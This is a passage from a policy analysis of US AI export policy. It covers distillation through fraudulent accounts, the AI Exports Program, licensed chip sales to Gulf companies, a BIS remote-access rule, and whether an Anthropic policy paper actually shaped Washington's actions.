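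The last two kinds of claim depend heavily on how the developer got access, so a law aimed at fraudulent accounts would fill the gap without making ordinary distillation a crime. It would also address most of Nathan Lambert's concern about American researchers who build on open models. But prosecutors would still struggle to bring engineers in Beijing to court, so the law would probably mostly affect the resellers and cloud companies in other countries that supply the accounts.

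### Selling American AI abroad

Anthropic's third request was for the administration to keep promoting exports of American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The department opened the programme that October by asking companies how it should work.

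The best-known early deals were made separately, through diplomacy and export licences. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the US and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that they planned to expand to five gigawatts. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Those licences covered only a small fraction of the chips the full campus would hold.

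In September, Congress advanced a related bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This would address the price advantage of Chinese models in other countries more directly than selling data centres does, though someone would still have to fund the development of American models good enough to compete.

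The government wants to sell AI widely and control it tightly, which is difficult to do at once. BIS (2026) committed itself to both when it announced the November rule. The five countries that now need licences include promising markets for American AI, and in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario Huawei and Alibaba do well in lower-cost markets like these. A Malaysian company that has to wait for an American licence may buy from Huawei instead, if Huawei has chips to spare. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule.

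The rule exempts buyers with American headquarters, so it may also steer these countries towards renting from American cloud companies instead of owning data centres. That suits Washington, which can supervise American companies more easily, but governments that want their own AI infrastructure will like it less.

After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the administration restricted foreign access to both models because of their hacking abilities and a reported way around their safeguards, according to the American Action Forum. The government was then restricting exports of some of the best American AI while running a programme to promote American AI exports. The November rule, by contrast, removed the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, which the government had never enforced.

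Anthropic's position has changed too. In 2025 it strongly supported the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries, and a year later it asked Washington to promote exports. These positions are compatible if American companies sell mainly to buyers who accept security conditions, but the paper leaves open the hard question of how strict those conditions should be.

### Whether the paper changed anything

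The paper's three requests closely match policies that were already under way, so it is hard to find a measure that Washington took because of the paper. Committees had approved the bills on tracking, equipment and Blackwell sales before 14 May, and the distillation memo and the exports programme also came before that date. According to the paper, many in Congress and the administration had "championed" all three causes.

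The Megaspeed affair is another likely explanation for most of what happened afterwards. BIS issued the remote-access rule a week after Huang resigned, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was publicly criticising the Commerce Department for acting too late on Megaspeed. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Neither BIS nor Moolenaar mentioned Anthropic. The affair also gave Congress a reason to act on smuggling just as it was finishing the defence bill.

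Anthropic kept lobbying, and in July it again called for tighter controls and cited distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The three bills went into the Senate's package the same week, but they had been moving through Congress for months with support from many other groups. The administration was also unlikely to take Anthropic's advice, since the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

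Anthropic has probably had more influence on distillation, though through its evidence rather than the paper. It published its count of fraudulent accounts in February, and the committee approved H.R. 8283 in April. Anthropic had already publicly named four of the six Chinese companies that the security agencies accused in September. OpenAI had made its own accusations, and the agencies presumably had other sources, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. But few people outside the American AI companies could have supplied this information, whereas many people in Washington were already arguing for chip controls.
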